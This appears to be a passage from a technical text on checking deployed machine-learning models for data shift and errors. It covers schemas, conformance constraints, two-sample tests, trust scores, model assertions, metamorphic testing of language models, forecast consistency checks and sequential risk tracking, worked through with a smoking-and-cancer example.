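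The simplest comparison uses a schema, which sets constraints on each column, such as its type, its range and how often it may be empty. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool from Google, generates a schema from past data for a user to approve. When a new dataset violates the schema, the user decides whether to fix the data or update the schema (*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, 2021). According to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Google validates petabytes of production data every day. Amazon's tool Deequ, described in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, also profiles datasets and suggests constraints.

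A schema would catch an impossible age or a blood test entered as text, but not a wrong value that is plausible. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new release of the Facebook app with broken audio. A column that records whether the sound is muted would still contain valid values, but they would no longer reflect what users wanted. Shankar and colleagues, who built a validation system at Meta, report that most machine-learning pipelines have some schema validation but still suffer from corrupted data.

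### Conformance constraints

Sometimes every value in a record is normal but the combination is odd. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with flight records. Arrival time minus departure time minus duration should be close to zero, and for four daytime flights it is 0, −5, 5 and −2 minutes. For a flight that leaves at 22:30 and lands at 06:10, it is −1,438 minutes, because the clock starts again at midnight.

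A conformance constraint puts bounds on a weighted sum of the numerical columns A₁ to Aₘ:

lower bound ≤ c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … + cₘAₘ ≤ upper bound.

Fariha and colleagues set the bounds at four standard deviations on either side of the sum's mean in the training data. If they used the smallest and largest training values instead, a single odd record could widen the bounds.

Most choices of coefficients give a useless constraint, because the sum varies so much that almost any record satisfies it. Sums that hardly vary are informative, because their bounds are narrow and the lack of variation usually comes from a relation between the columns that the model may have relied on. Fariha and colleagues prove that if two sums have an absolute correlation of at least 0.5, some combination of them varies less than either. The constraint on that combination is stricter for records that go against the correlation.

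They find the sums as follows:

1. Drop the columns that aren't numerical and add a column of ones.
2. For every pair of columns, multiply the two values in each record and add up the products. Arrange the totals in a matrix and compute its eigenvectors.
3. Treat each eigenvector as a set of coefficients, after removing the one for the column of ones and rescaling the rest.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation σ of each sum in the training data, and set the bounds.
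5. Give each constraint a weight proportional to 1/log(2 + σ), so that sums with less variation count for more.

This is a slight variation on principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table with a few uncorrelated sums. Analysts normally keep the sums with the most variance and discard the rest. Fariha and colleagues keep them all and give the most weight to those with low variance.

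To score a record, the method measures how far each sum lies outside its bounds, in standard deviations of that sum over the training data. It converts each distance d to 1 − e⁻ᵈ and takes the weighted average over all the constraints. A record that violates no constraint scores 0, and the overnight flight scores almost 1 on the constraint above.

The method also learns separate constraints for each value of any categorical column with at most 50 values, such as each month or type of scanner. A value that never appeared in training counts as a full violation.

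The running time grows linearly with the number of records and with the cube of the number of columns. With about 40 columns, 6 million records took only a few seconds. The program can read one record at a time, so it needs memory only for the matrix.

Fariha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust predictions for records that violate a constraint. Suppose that weight loss exactly equalled smoke exposure in all the training data. Then X, Z and (X + Z)/2 would give the same predictions on those data, and nobody could tell from the training error which one the model had learned. But for a patient with X = 2 and Z = −1, they would predict 2, −1 and 0.5. Fariha and colleagues call a record unsafe if two functions that the model could have learned agree on all the training data but disagree on that record. They prove that some constraint identifies exactly the unsafe records,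 but it may not be linear, so their method may not find it.

### One patient or a batch of patients

In the smoking example, suppose g was 1 in training and is −1 at a new hospital, so that the error of (X + Z)/2 rises from 0.5 to 3.5. X and Z each keep the same variance. If the data are Gaussian, each column has exactly the same distribution as before, so no check on a single column can detect the change. The method of Fariha and colleagues would check these two sums:

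| Quantity | Variance at g = 1 | Variance at g = −1 | Patients outside the bounds at g = 1 | Patients outside the bounds at g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 0.92X − 0.38Z | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.006% | 3% |
| 0.38X + 0.92Z | 3.41 | 2.00 | 0.006% | under 0.0001% |

Only the sum with the lower variance triggers more alarms. The other sum varies less at the new hospital than in training, so almost everyone falls within its bounds.

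A heavy smoker who has gained weight, with X = 2 and Z = −3.5, is about two standard deviations from the mean in each column. But 0.92X − 0.38Z is 3.19 for this patient, just outside the bound of 3.06. The score on that constraint is 0.15, and the weighted average is 0.09.

The check still misses 97% of the new patients, because most of them would have been plausible at the old hospital too. A batch of patients provides more information than a single patient. In a batch of 20, the chance that at least one falls outside the bounds is 46%. The hospital could instead compute the variance of 0.92X − 0.38Z over all 20 and compare it with 0.59. With a threshold that gives the same rate of false alarms, about one batch in 800, this test would detect the change 88% of the time.

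However, a program can check a single patient's data before anyone acts on the prediction, while a batch test has to wait for 20 patients. The hospital can use both.

The alarm also doesn't depend on which model the hospital uses, so it would sound just as often for the model that uses X alone, even though that model's error stays at 1. Fariha and colleagues accept such false alarms in exchange for a check that needs no access to the model.

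### Experiments with flights and body sensors

Fariha and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict flight delays from 5.4 million records of daytime flights. They learned the constraints from the same records with the delay values removed, then tested the regression and the constraints on three other sets of flights.

| Flights | Average violation | Average error in predicted delay (minutes) |
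|---|---|---|
| Training data (daytime) | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| Other daytime flights | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| Overnight flights | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| Mixture of both | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The violation and the error rise together. The mixture adds little evidence for this, though, because both of its figures are what we would expect if 32% of its flights were overnight. In a sample of 1,000 flights from the mixture, every flight with a high violation also had a high error, but a few flights had a high error and a low violation.

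This shows that the method can find a broken relation that nobody specified in advance. But a rule that flags any flight with an arrival time before its departure time would have found the same flights. For ordinary daytime flights, the violation is near zero even though the predictions are wrong by 19 minutes on average, so the score is little help in deciding which of those predictions to trust.

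The second experiment used sensor readings from 15 people, with 36 numerical columns. Fariha and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise each person while lying, sitting or standing, then added readings of the same people walking and running to the test data. As the share of walking and running increased, the violation score and the loss of accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.99. When they also added walking and running to the training data, the constraints became looser and the classifier lost less accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. These correlations compare whole batches, so they don't show that the violation score can identify individual wrong predictions.

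The average violation over a batch also measures drift, a change in the data over time. In one test, each of the 15 people started with one activity, and then one person after another switched to a different one. The average violation rose with each switch. A version without separate constraints for each person missed the gradual change, because the group was still doing much the same things. On 16 artificial datasets with known drift, the method closely tracked the true amount. A method that used only low-variance sums missed drift in some datasets where only some classes were affected, and one that used only high-variance sums often registered noise as drift.

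### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For a single column, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value where the two sets differ most in the share of cases below it. Images have too many columns for this to work well on the raw data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore reduces each image to a few numbers before comparing several tests on them.

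The experiments used small images of digits and objects, with a test set altered by noise, rotation, adversarial changes or the removal of one class. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all these alterations.

| New images | Outputs of the classifier | Raw pixels | Random network | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 43% | 21% |
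| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | not tested | 67% |

The first method applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities that the classifier gives each class, and the second applies it to each pixel. The third compresses each image with an untrained network and compares all the resulting numbers at once with the maximum mean discrepancy test. The fourth trains a new classifier to tell old images from new ones and checks whether it does better than chance. This method needs a lot of data because it uses half the images for training.

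The classifier's own outputs worked best overall, and the developer already has them. The theory behind using them assumes label shift, but they worked for many other shifts too. In the smoking example, the variance of the prediction (X + Z)/2 falls from 1.5 to 0.5 when g changes to −1. A range check would miss this because the new predictions are less extreme. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a 5% false alarm rate would start to detect it reliably at somewhat more than 100 patients. The variance test above needed far fewer, but we chose it knowing what kind of change to expect.

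Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. When Rabanser and colleagues strongly rotated, moved and enlarged the images, the test on the outputs detected the shift 70% of the time with 100 images. When they removed images of the digit 0 or its equivalent class, it detected the shift only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected slight noise at most 10% of the time, regardless of the number of images.

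Detection was also poor when only a tenth of the new images had changed, at 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead in that case.

### Scoring the reliability of single predictions

The methods so far check only the data, or the outputs as a group. To judge how far to trust one particular prediction, Saria and Subbaswamy suggest checking whether the new case is close to training cases (the density principle) and whether the model was accurate on those cases (the local fit principle).

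Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a trust score for classifiers. They first remove the most isolated training cases from each class, since these may be errors. The trust score is then

(distance to the nearest remaining case of any other class) / (distance to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class).

Suppose a new patient is at distance 1 from the nearest healthy patient and at distance 2 from the nearest ill one. The score is 2 if the model predicts "healthy" and 0.5 if it predicts "ill". The lower score is a warning that the prediction doesn't match the nearest case. But because the score is a ratio, distances of 10 and 20 give the same result as 1 and 2. The score therefore doesn't fully apply the density principle, and a developer may want to check the distances separately.

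Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-separated classes, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The best possible classifier may also be wrong about some patients, so the score can't identify every mistake.

On five small tabular datasets and with three kinds of classifier, the trust score was better than the classifier's own confidence at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, where the distances it relies on are less meaningful, the score gave little or no improvement, even when Jiang and colleagues computed those distances from a network's internal features. It had essentially no advantage on a set of photographs with 100 classes.

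Later work uses the trust score to improve conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability on average. Knowing how far down the classifier ranks the true label helps fit the sets to different kinds of case. This rank is unknown for a new case, so *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the trust score as a substitute. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) gives an example with two correlated inputs in which conformal prediction alone fails to flag two untrustworthy predictions.

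Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from different data of the same kind. The standard way to do this is the bootstrap, which draws many new training sets from the original one, with some cases repeated and others missing, and trains a model on each. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), needs only one trained model:

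1. For each training case, compute the gradient, which shows how that case pulls on the model's parameters.
2. Compute the Hessian, a matrix that shows how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters change.
3. Draw a new training set as in the bootstrap, and use the gradients and the Hessian to estimate the parameters that retraining would give.
4. Predict the new case with those parameters.
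5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The standard deviation of the predictions is the uncertainty score.

With many training cases, the square of this score is roughly a sum of the squared errors on those cases, each multiplied by the case's similarity to the new one. The score therefore reflects how well the model fits similar training cases. It also reflects the density of the training data, because it is lower where the data strongly determine the parameters. The model defines the similarity, so two patients can count as similar even if their raw inputs are far apart.

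In the smoking example, suppose a linear model was trained on 1,000 patients when g was 1. The audit's score is about 0.04 for a patient with X = 2 and Z = 2, and about 0.08 for one with X = 2 and Z = −2. It correctly marks the second patient's prediction as more doubtful. But if g is now −1, the best prediction for that patient is 2, and the model predicts 0. The score is far smaller than this error because all the resampled training sets come from the time when g was 1. A hospital can use such scores to rank patients, but not to estimate the likely size of an error after a shift.

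Schulam and Saria tested RUE with a small neural network on eight standard regression datasets. For most datasets and most definitions of a large error, RUE identified large errors better than three alternatives, including one that used only the density of the inputs. But for predictions of a power plant's output, all the methods had an AUC below 0.56, barely better than guessing. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the experiment doesn't measure performance after a shift.

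The method also needs a lot of computation and memory for large models. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters needs a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations that avoid storing it but leave testing them to future work.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a related risk score for a different purpose, predicting how AI models would perform on benchmarks they have not been run on. The score combines the disagreement between several predictors with the amount of data supporting each prediction. A developer can accept the predictions with low scores and run the benchmarks for the others.

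### False alarms

People start to ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. Engineers at Meta originally received an alert whenever the share of non-empty values in a column fell by more than 30%, but so many of the alerts were false that they silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but eventually abandoned the method because it took too much work. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports the same problem with existing checks on columns of text.

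Some of these alarms follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day and checks 40 Gaussian quantities for each, or 40,000 checks a day. The last column below shows how many patients a check on 0.92X − 0.38Z would flag after g changes to −1.

| Width of the bounds | False alarms a day | New patients flagged at g = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1,820 | 28% |
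| 3 standard deviations | 108 | 10% |
| 4 standard deviations | 2.5 | 3% |

Four standard deviations is therefore a sensible choice for checking single patients, and the hospital can use a batch test to make up for the lower rate of detection. However, real data are often not Gaussian, and for some distributions up to 6.25% of ordinary values can lie more than four standard deviations from the mean. A developer should therefore count the alarms on held-out data before relying on the bounds.

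A short history also causes false alarms. Shankar and colleagues describe a simple method that compares a daily statistic with its mean over the previous seven days and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set number of standard deviations. Suppose the limit is three standard deviations and the statistic is Gaussian and stable. With a long history, the check would raise a false alarm on 0.27% of days. With only seven days, the rate rises to about 3%, because seven values give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation. For 10,000 columns, that is about 310 false alarms a day instead of 27.

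Repeated testing adds to the problem. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a month, and raises about 18 a year. If a real fault occurs on one day in 100 and the test always catches it, about five out of six alarms are still false.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues apply it across the numbers that describe an image and find that it harms detection surprisingly little. For 100 columns tested every day for a year, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 0.0000014 for each test. This stricter threshold moderately increases the amount of data needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a column's mean has moved by a fifth of a standard deviation, a test needs about 200 patients at the 5% level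 and about 800 at the stricter level.

Grouping correlated columns also helps. Shankar and colleagues' method, GATE, compares each group's statistics with those of several earlier days, so that an ordinary Monday doesn't trigger an alarm just because it differs from Sunday. On Instagram data, its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Most alarms could still be false after such an improvement, for example if precision rose from 20% to 42%. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a method that learns constraints from earlier runs of the same process. On 2,000 production pipelines in large-scale use, it did substantially better than commercial tools and general anomaly-detection methods, and it worked with as little as seven days of history.

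Stricter thresholds don't remove alarms about real but trivial differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference even between the official training and test images of the MNIST digits (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With enough data, a test will detect almost any difference, so detecting one doesn't show that it matters for the model.

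### Changes that the inputs can't reveal

All these checks can miss a concept shift, in which the relation between the inputs and the target changes. Suppose a hospital buys a more sensitive scanner and now records every cancer as one unit more extensive than before. Smoke exposure and weight loss stay the same, so X and Z have the same joint distribution as in training, but the error of (X + Z)/2 rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

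No schema, conformance constraint or two-sample test on the inputs can detect this, however many patients the hospital has. Testing the model's outputs doesn't help either, because the same inputs produce the same predictions. The trust score and RUE use only the new inputs, the old data and the fixed model, so they don't change either.

Shifts tend to occur together, so a check may still raise an alarm. For example, a new treatment protocol may also change which tests doctors order. But a hospital can't count on this, so it also needs to collect some outcomes. In the scanner example, ten patients with known outcomes would usually be enough to detect the error, because the model's predictions for them would be too low by about 1 on average, with a standard error of 0.22.

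## Checking a model's outputs against rules they must obey

Some wrong outputs can be recognised without knowing the true answer. Suppose a program that detects vehicles finds a car in one frame of a video, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third. At least one of those outputs is probably wrong, because cars rarely vanish for a fraction of a second. Checking the input frames wouldn't reveal the problem, since nothing about them is unusual.

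*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls a function that recognises such cases a model assertion. It takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means no sign of an error. A self-driving car, for example, may have a camera and a LIDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses. An assertion could count the vehicles that the LIDAR model detects but the camera model doesn't. If the count is above zero, at least one of the two models is wrong, but the count doesn't show which.

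Many assertions require something to stay the same over time. To write one with Kang and colleagues' software, a developer specifies

- an identifier, such as a particular vehicle,
- the attributes that should not change for that identifier, such as the type of vehicle, and
- a time T, within which the identifier should not both appear and disappear.

For heart rhythms, T is 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least that much signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A model that switches to this diagnosis and back within 30 seconds has probably made a mistake.

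### Video, LIDAR and heart rhythms

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines of code, and inspected 50 alarms from each.

| Data | Reason for the alarm | Alarms with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| TV news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| ECG (heart signal) | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
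| Street video | A vehicle disappears and reappears | 96% |
| Street video | A vehicle appears too briefly | 88% |
| Street video | Three vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Self-driving car | Camera and LIDAR disagree | 98% |

These false alarm rates are very low, though 50 alarms are too few to tell a precision of 100% from one of 94%. But the table doesn't show how many errors the assertions missed. Kang and colleagues measured this only for human labels. They bought labels for 1,000 video frames and found that 32 of the 469 labels were wrong. An assertion that the same vehicle should have the same label in every frame caught four of the 32.

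Assertions can also catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the street video, some of the errors they caught had higher confidence than about 94% of the detector's outputs. A developer who reviewed only the least confident outputs would miss these errors.

### Choosing data to label and correcting labels

Developers can also use the alarms to decide which data people should label. Kang and colleagues' method works in rounds:

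1. In the first round, pick cases at random from those that triggered each assertion.
2. Label them, retrain the model and count how much less often each assertion now raises an alarm.
3. In the next round, take more cases from the assertions whose alarms fell the most, and prefer cases with high severity scores. Spend a quarter of the budget on random picks from all the assertions, so that none is neglected.
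4. If no assertion's alarms fell by at least 1%, pick cases at random or by the model's uncertainty instead.

They scored the vehicle detectors by mean average precision, which is 100 for a detector that finds every vehicle without false detections. On the street video, the method reached 62 with 40% fewer labels than random selection or selection by uncertainty. After five rounds it was 1.5 points ahead of both, but they ran each trial only twice. On the ECG data, where they had only one assertion, it did about as well as selection by uncertainty.

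The third use needs no human labels. When an attribute changes, the software proposes the most common value as the correct one. When a vehicle disappears for a moment, a rule written by the developer can fill in its position from the neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained the models on these "weak" labels. The detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on the street video and from 10.6 to 14.1 on the self-driving data, where the LIDAR model supplied the missing vehicles. On the ECG data, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

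This is a form of domain adaptation. The street detector had learned from still photographs, which couldn't show that objects persist from frame to frame, and the assertion supplied that information. But the assertion can only correct occasional errors. If the detector labels a van as a car in eight frames out of ten, the most common label is "car", and retraining on it trains the model to label the van as a car in all ten.

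### Metamorphic relations

A developer can also deliberately create related inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule that if two inputs are related in a known way, their outputs must be too. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for x and −x, and a tester can check this without knowing the square of x. *Metamorphic testing* dates from 1998, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a response to the "oracle problem", which is that for many systems nobody can easily determine the right output.

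Some relations require the output to stay the same, and researchers often call checks of these relations "invariance tests". In vision, Kang and colleagues give the example that changing an object's colour should not change the label a detector gives it. In language, paraphrasing the input should not change the answer. Other relations require the output to change in a known direction. For example, adding a positive sentence to a review should make its predicted sentiment more positive.

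A developer can use an invariance test to check for a shortcut they already suspect. With the X-rays from the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a developer could paint over the metal token in the corner of each image and see whether the model's predictions change. A change would show that the model relies on the token. Even if nothing changes, the model may still rely on which hospital took the X-ray, because most other regions of the image also reveal the hospital.

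A directional relation can become false after a shift. In the smoking example, a developer might require that more weight loss never lowers the predicted extent of the cancer. At g = −1, the best predictor is (X − Z)/2, which violates this rule, while the failing model (X + Z)/2 satisfies it.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2). The models violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether one statement implied or ruled out a second. It correctly answered that the first did neither, but changed its answer after a paraphrase.

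Three people checked 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. This precision is far below that of Kang and colleagues' assertions, mainly because language is harder to change in a controlled way. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" but still required the same answer. In other cases, the program that compared the answers flagged two correct replies as a violation because they were worded differently, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether it helps to use explanations of the model's output to choose which words to change, and to check that the change preserved the meaning.

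Randomness also causes violations, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests nine more times, only 28% failed every time. A developer should therefore repeat a failed test before concluding that the changed wording caused the failure.

Since their data came with correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also compare the two kinds of test:

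| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relation held for nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. A violation is still informative, because the original answer was wrong in 48% of tests where the relation was violated, compared with 34% where it held. In 11% of all tests, the relation was violated even though the original answer was correct. These violations may point to errors in the second answer, which the labels alone could not reveal.

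### Forecasts whose truth nobody knows yet

Nobody knows yet what will happen in 2028, but forecasts about it must still obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. The two should add up to 100%. If someone used these forecasts as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the predicted outcome happens, a trader could sell them one of each for $1.10. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the trader would gain 10 cents whoever won.

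Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where each trade moves the price. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its negation, this profit is

−2 ln[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

The profit is about 0.01 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, and 0.057 for p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, although p + q differs from 1 by 0.1 in both cases. The second pair scores worse because its two forecasts imply an 11% and a 1% chance of the same event, an elevenfold difference.

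Paleka and colleagues counted a violation whenever the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, violated four of their ten rules on questions from forecasting websites and on questions written from news articles.

| Rule | Requirement | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
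| Paraphrase | Equal forecasts for both wordings | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

They also compared each model's consistency with its accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Models that broke the conditional rule more tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so that rule is a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

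Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a rule and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with other rules. A model that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Such cases are a reason to use several rules.

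Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts, at least when they answer each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search and found that the probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically summed to about 0.2 more or less than 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. Its two consistency measures compare outcomes of the same event, such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 and above $220,000. A model that sees such outcomes side by side can easily put them in order.

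### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Yuan and colleagues use an example to show why repair is difficult. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second forecast can't be higher than the first. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast less accurate, because that forecast was already correct.

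Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. For rules like these, the smallest correction cannot increase the total squared error across all the related forecasts, because the truth also satisfies the rules. But it may make an individual forecast less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues' own method revises forecasts using the reasoning behind them. For each question, one language model writes related questions, such as its negation, and GPT-5.1 answers each with a probability and its reasoning. A smaller model then reads all of these together and revises the forecasts. They trained this smaller model to be accurate, obey the rules and stay close to the original forecasts.

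| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest correction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their own method, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the evidence behind each forecast helps in deciding which number to change. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also describes several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. It proposes a training penalty for incoherence in general instead of separate penalties for a few rules.

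### Who writes the rules

Kang and colleagues' rules came from people who knew the data. Medical researchers had noticed that the ECG model's diagnoses switched back and forth too quickly, and engineers at a self-driving company had seen the camera and LIDAR models disagree. Such rules tend to be precise, but they cover only the errors that someone has noticed or imagined. They also depend on how the data were collected. The self-driving dataset had only two frames a second, too few for the rule about disappearing vehicles to work.

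Developers who build products on language models often write assertions that check the model's output. If a prompt asks for a summary in three sentences, a short function can count the sentences and request a new summary when the count is wrong. Vaguer requirements, such as a professional tone, usually need another language model to judge the output, and that model can also be wrong.

In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model can draft these rules from the developer's prompt. They collected 2,087 prompts and 12,623 rules. They consider a rule good if it is specific to the task and easy to measure, like "no more than five highlights" for a financial summary. They reject "highlights should be specific" as too vague, and a rule requiring correct spelling as irrelevant to the particular task.

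Reviewers added an average of 1.35 rules per prompt to GPT-4o's first drafts and removed 1.1. After GPT-4o checked its lists for omissions and then for bad rules, reviewers added fewer than 0.02 rules per prompt and removed fewer than 0.2. Two small models trained on the finished lists scored about 21% higher than GPT-4o at reproducing such lists. However, GPT-4o wrote the lists and people checked only a sample, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o's revised lists more than with what developers want. Rules drafted from a prompt also can't cover a requirement the developer forgot to mention, unless the drafting model guesses it.

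Another option is to mine rules from past data, as Daikon does for programs and conformance constraints do for tables. When the data include a model's outputs, the mined rules may describe how the model behaves instead of what is true. For the smoking model, a program would soon find that the prediction always equals X/2 + Z/2. This rule still holds at g = −1, when the model's error is seven times as large as in training, so checking it would not reveal the larger error. A person should therefore check whether a correct model would have to obey each mined rule.

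### Errors that satisfy every rule

Outputs can obey the rules and still be wrong. A detector that never reports a vehicle never breaks the rule about disappearing vehicles. A summary can meet a requirement of exactly three sentences even if all three are false. After the change of scanner in the earlier example, the model's predictions are too low on average but remain as consistent with each other as before.

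Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in language models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times, with some randomness in the model's answers. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated questioning may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

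One common detector runs the same question through the model several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of error. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between answers, but 0.36 to 0.54 for errors the model repeated, which is no better than guessing.

A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to recognise wrong answers from the internal activations of both the model that wrote the answer and a second model that read it. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, adding the second model's activations raised the AUC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But the classifier needs training examples with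 known answers, and a second model is less useful if both models learned the same misconception from similar text.

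## Finding out what changed and how much it matters

An alarm from any of these checks shows that the data or the outputs have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Suppose a hospital starts serving an area where smoking habits vary more. A two-sample test on smoke exposure will raise an alarm, but the error of (X + Z)/2 stays at 0.5 as long as g is 1. If g has changed instead, the error may be several times higher. The hospital has to find out how much the error has risen and which mechanism changed before it can choose a remedy.

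### Tracking the error as outcomes arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the model's average loss by more than a tolerance that the developer sets. Their test needs true outcomes for at least some new cases, though these may arrive late. The loss must also have a fixed maximum. In the smoking example, we can count a prediction as wrong if it misses Y by more than 1. The test then works as follows:

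1. Use held-out records from the old environment to compute an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
2. Each time new outcomes arrive, compute a lower confidence bound on the error rate since the model went into use.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

If the upper bound on the old rate is 18% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the new rate exceeds 23%.

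An ordinary confidence bound doesn't work in step 2 because recomputing it as data come in adds false alarms, just as repeating a drift test every day does. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, one of which comes from a betting argument. A gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the error rate is above some claimed value. If the error rate is in fact that value, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The lower bound is the lowest claimed value against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

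If each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the hospital keeps monitoring. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network trained on clean images of digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently did significant harm. A drift test could have raised an alarm over any of these changes.

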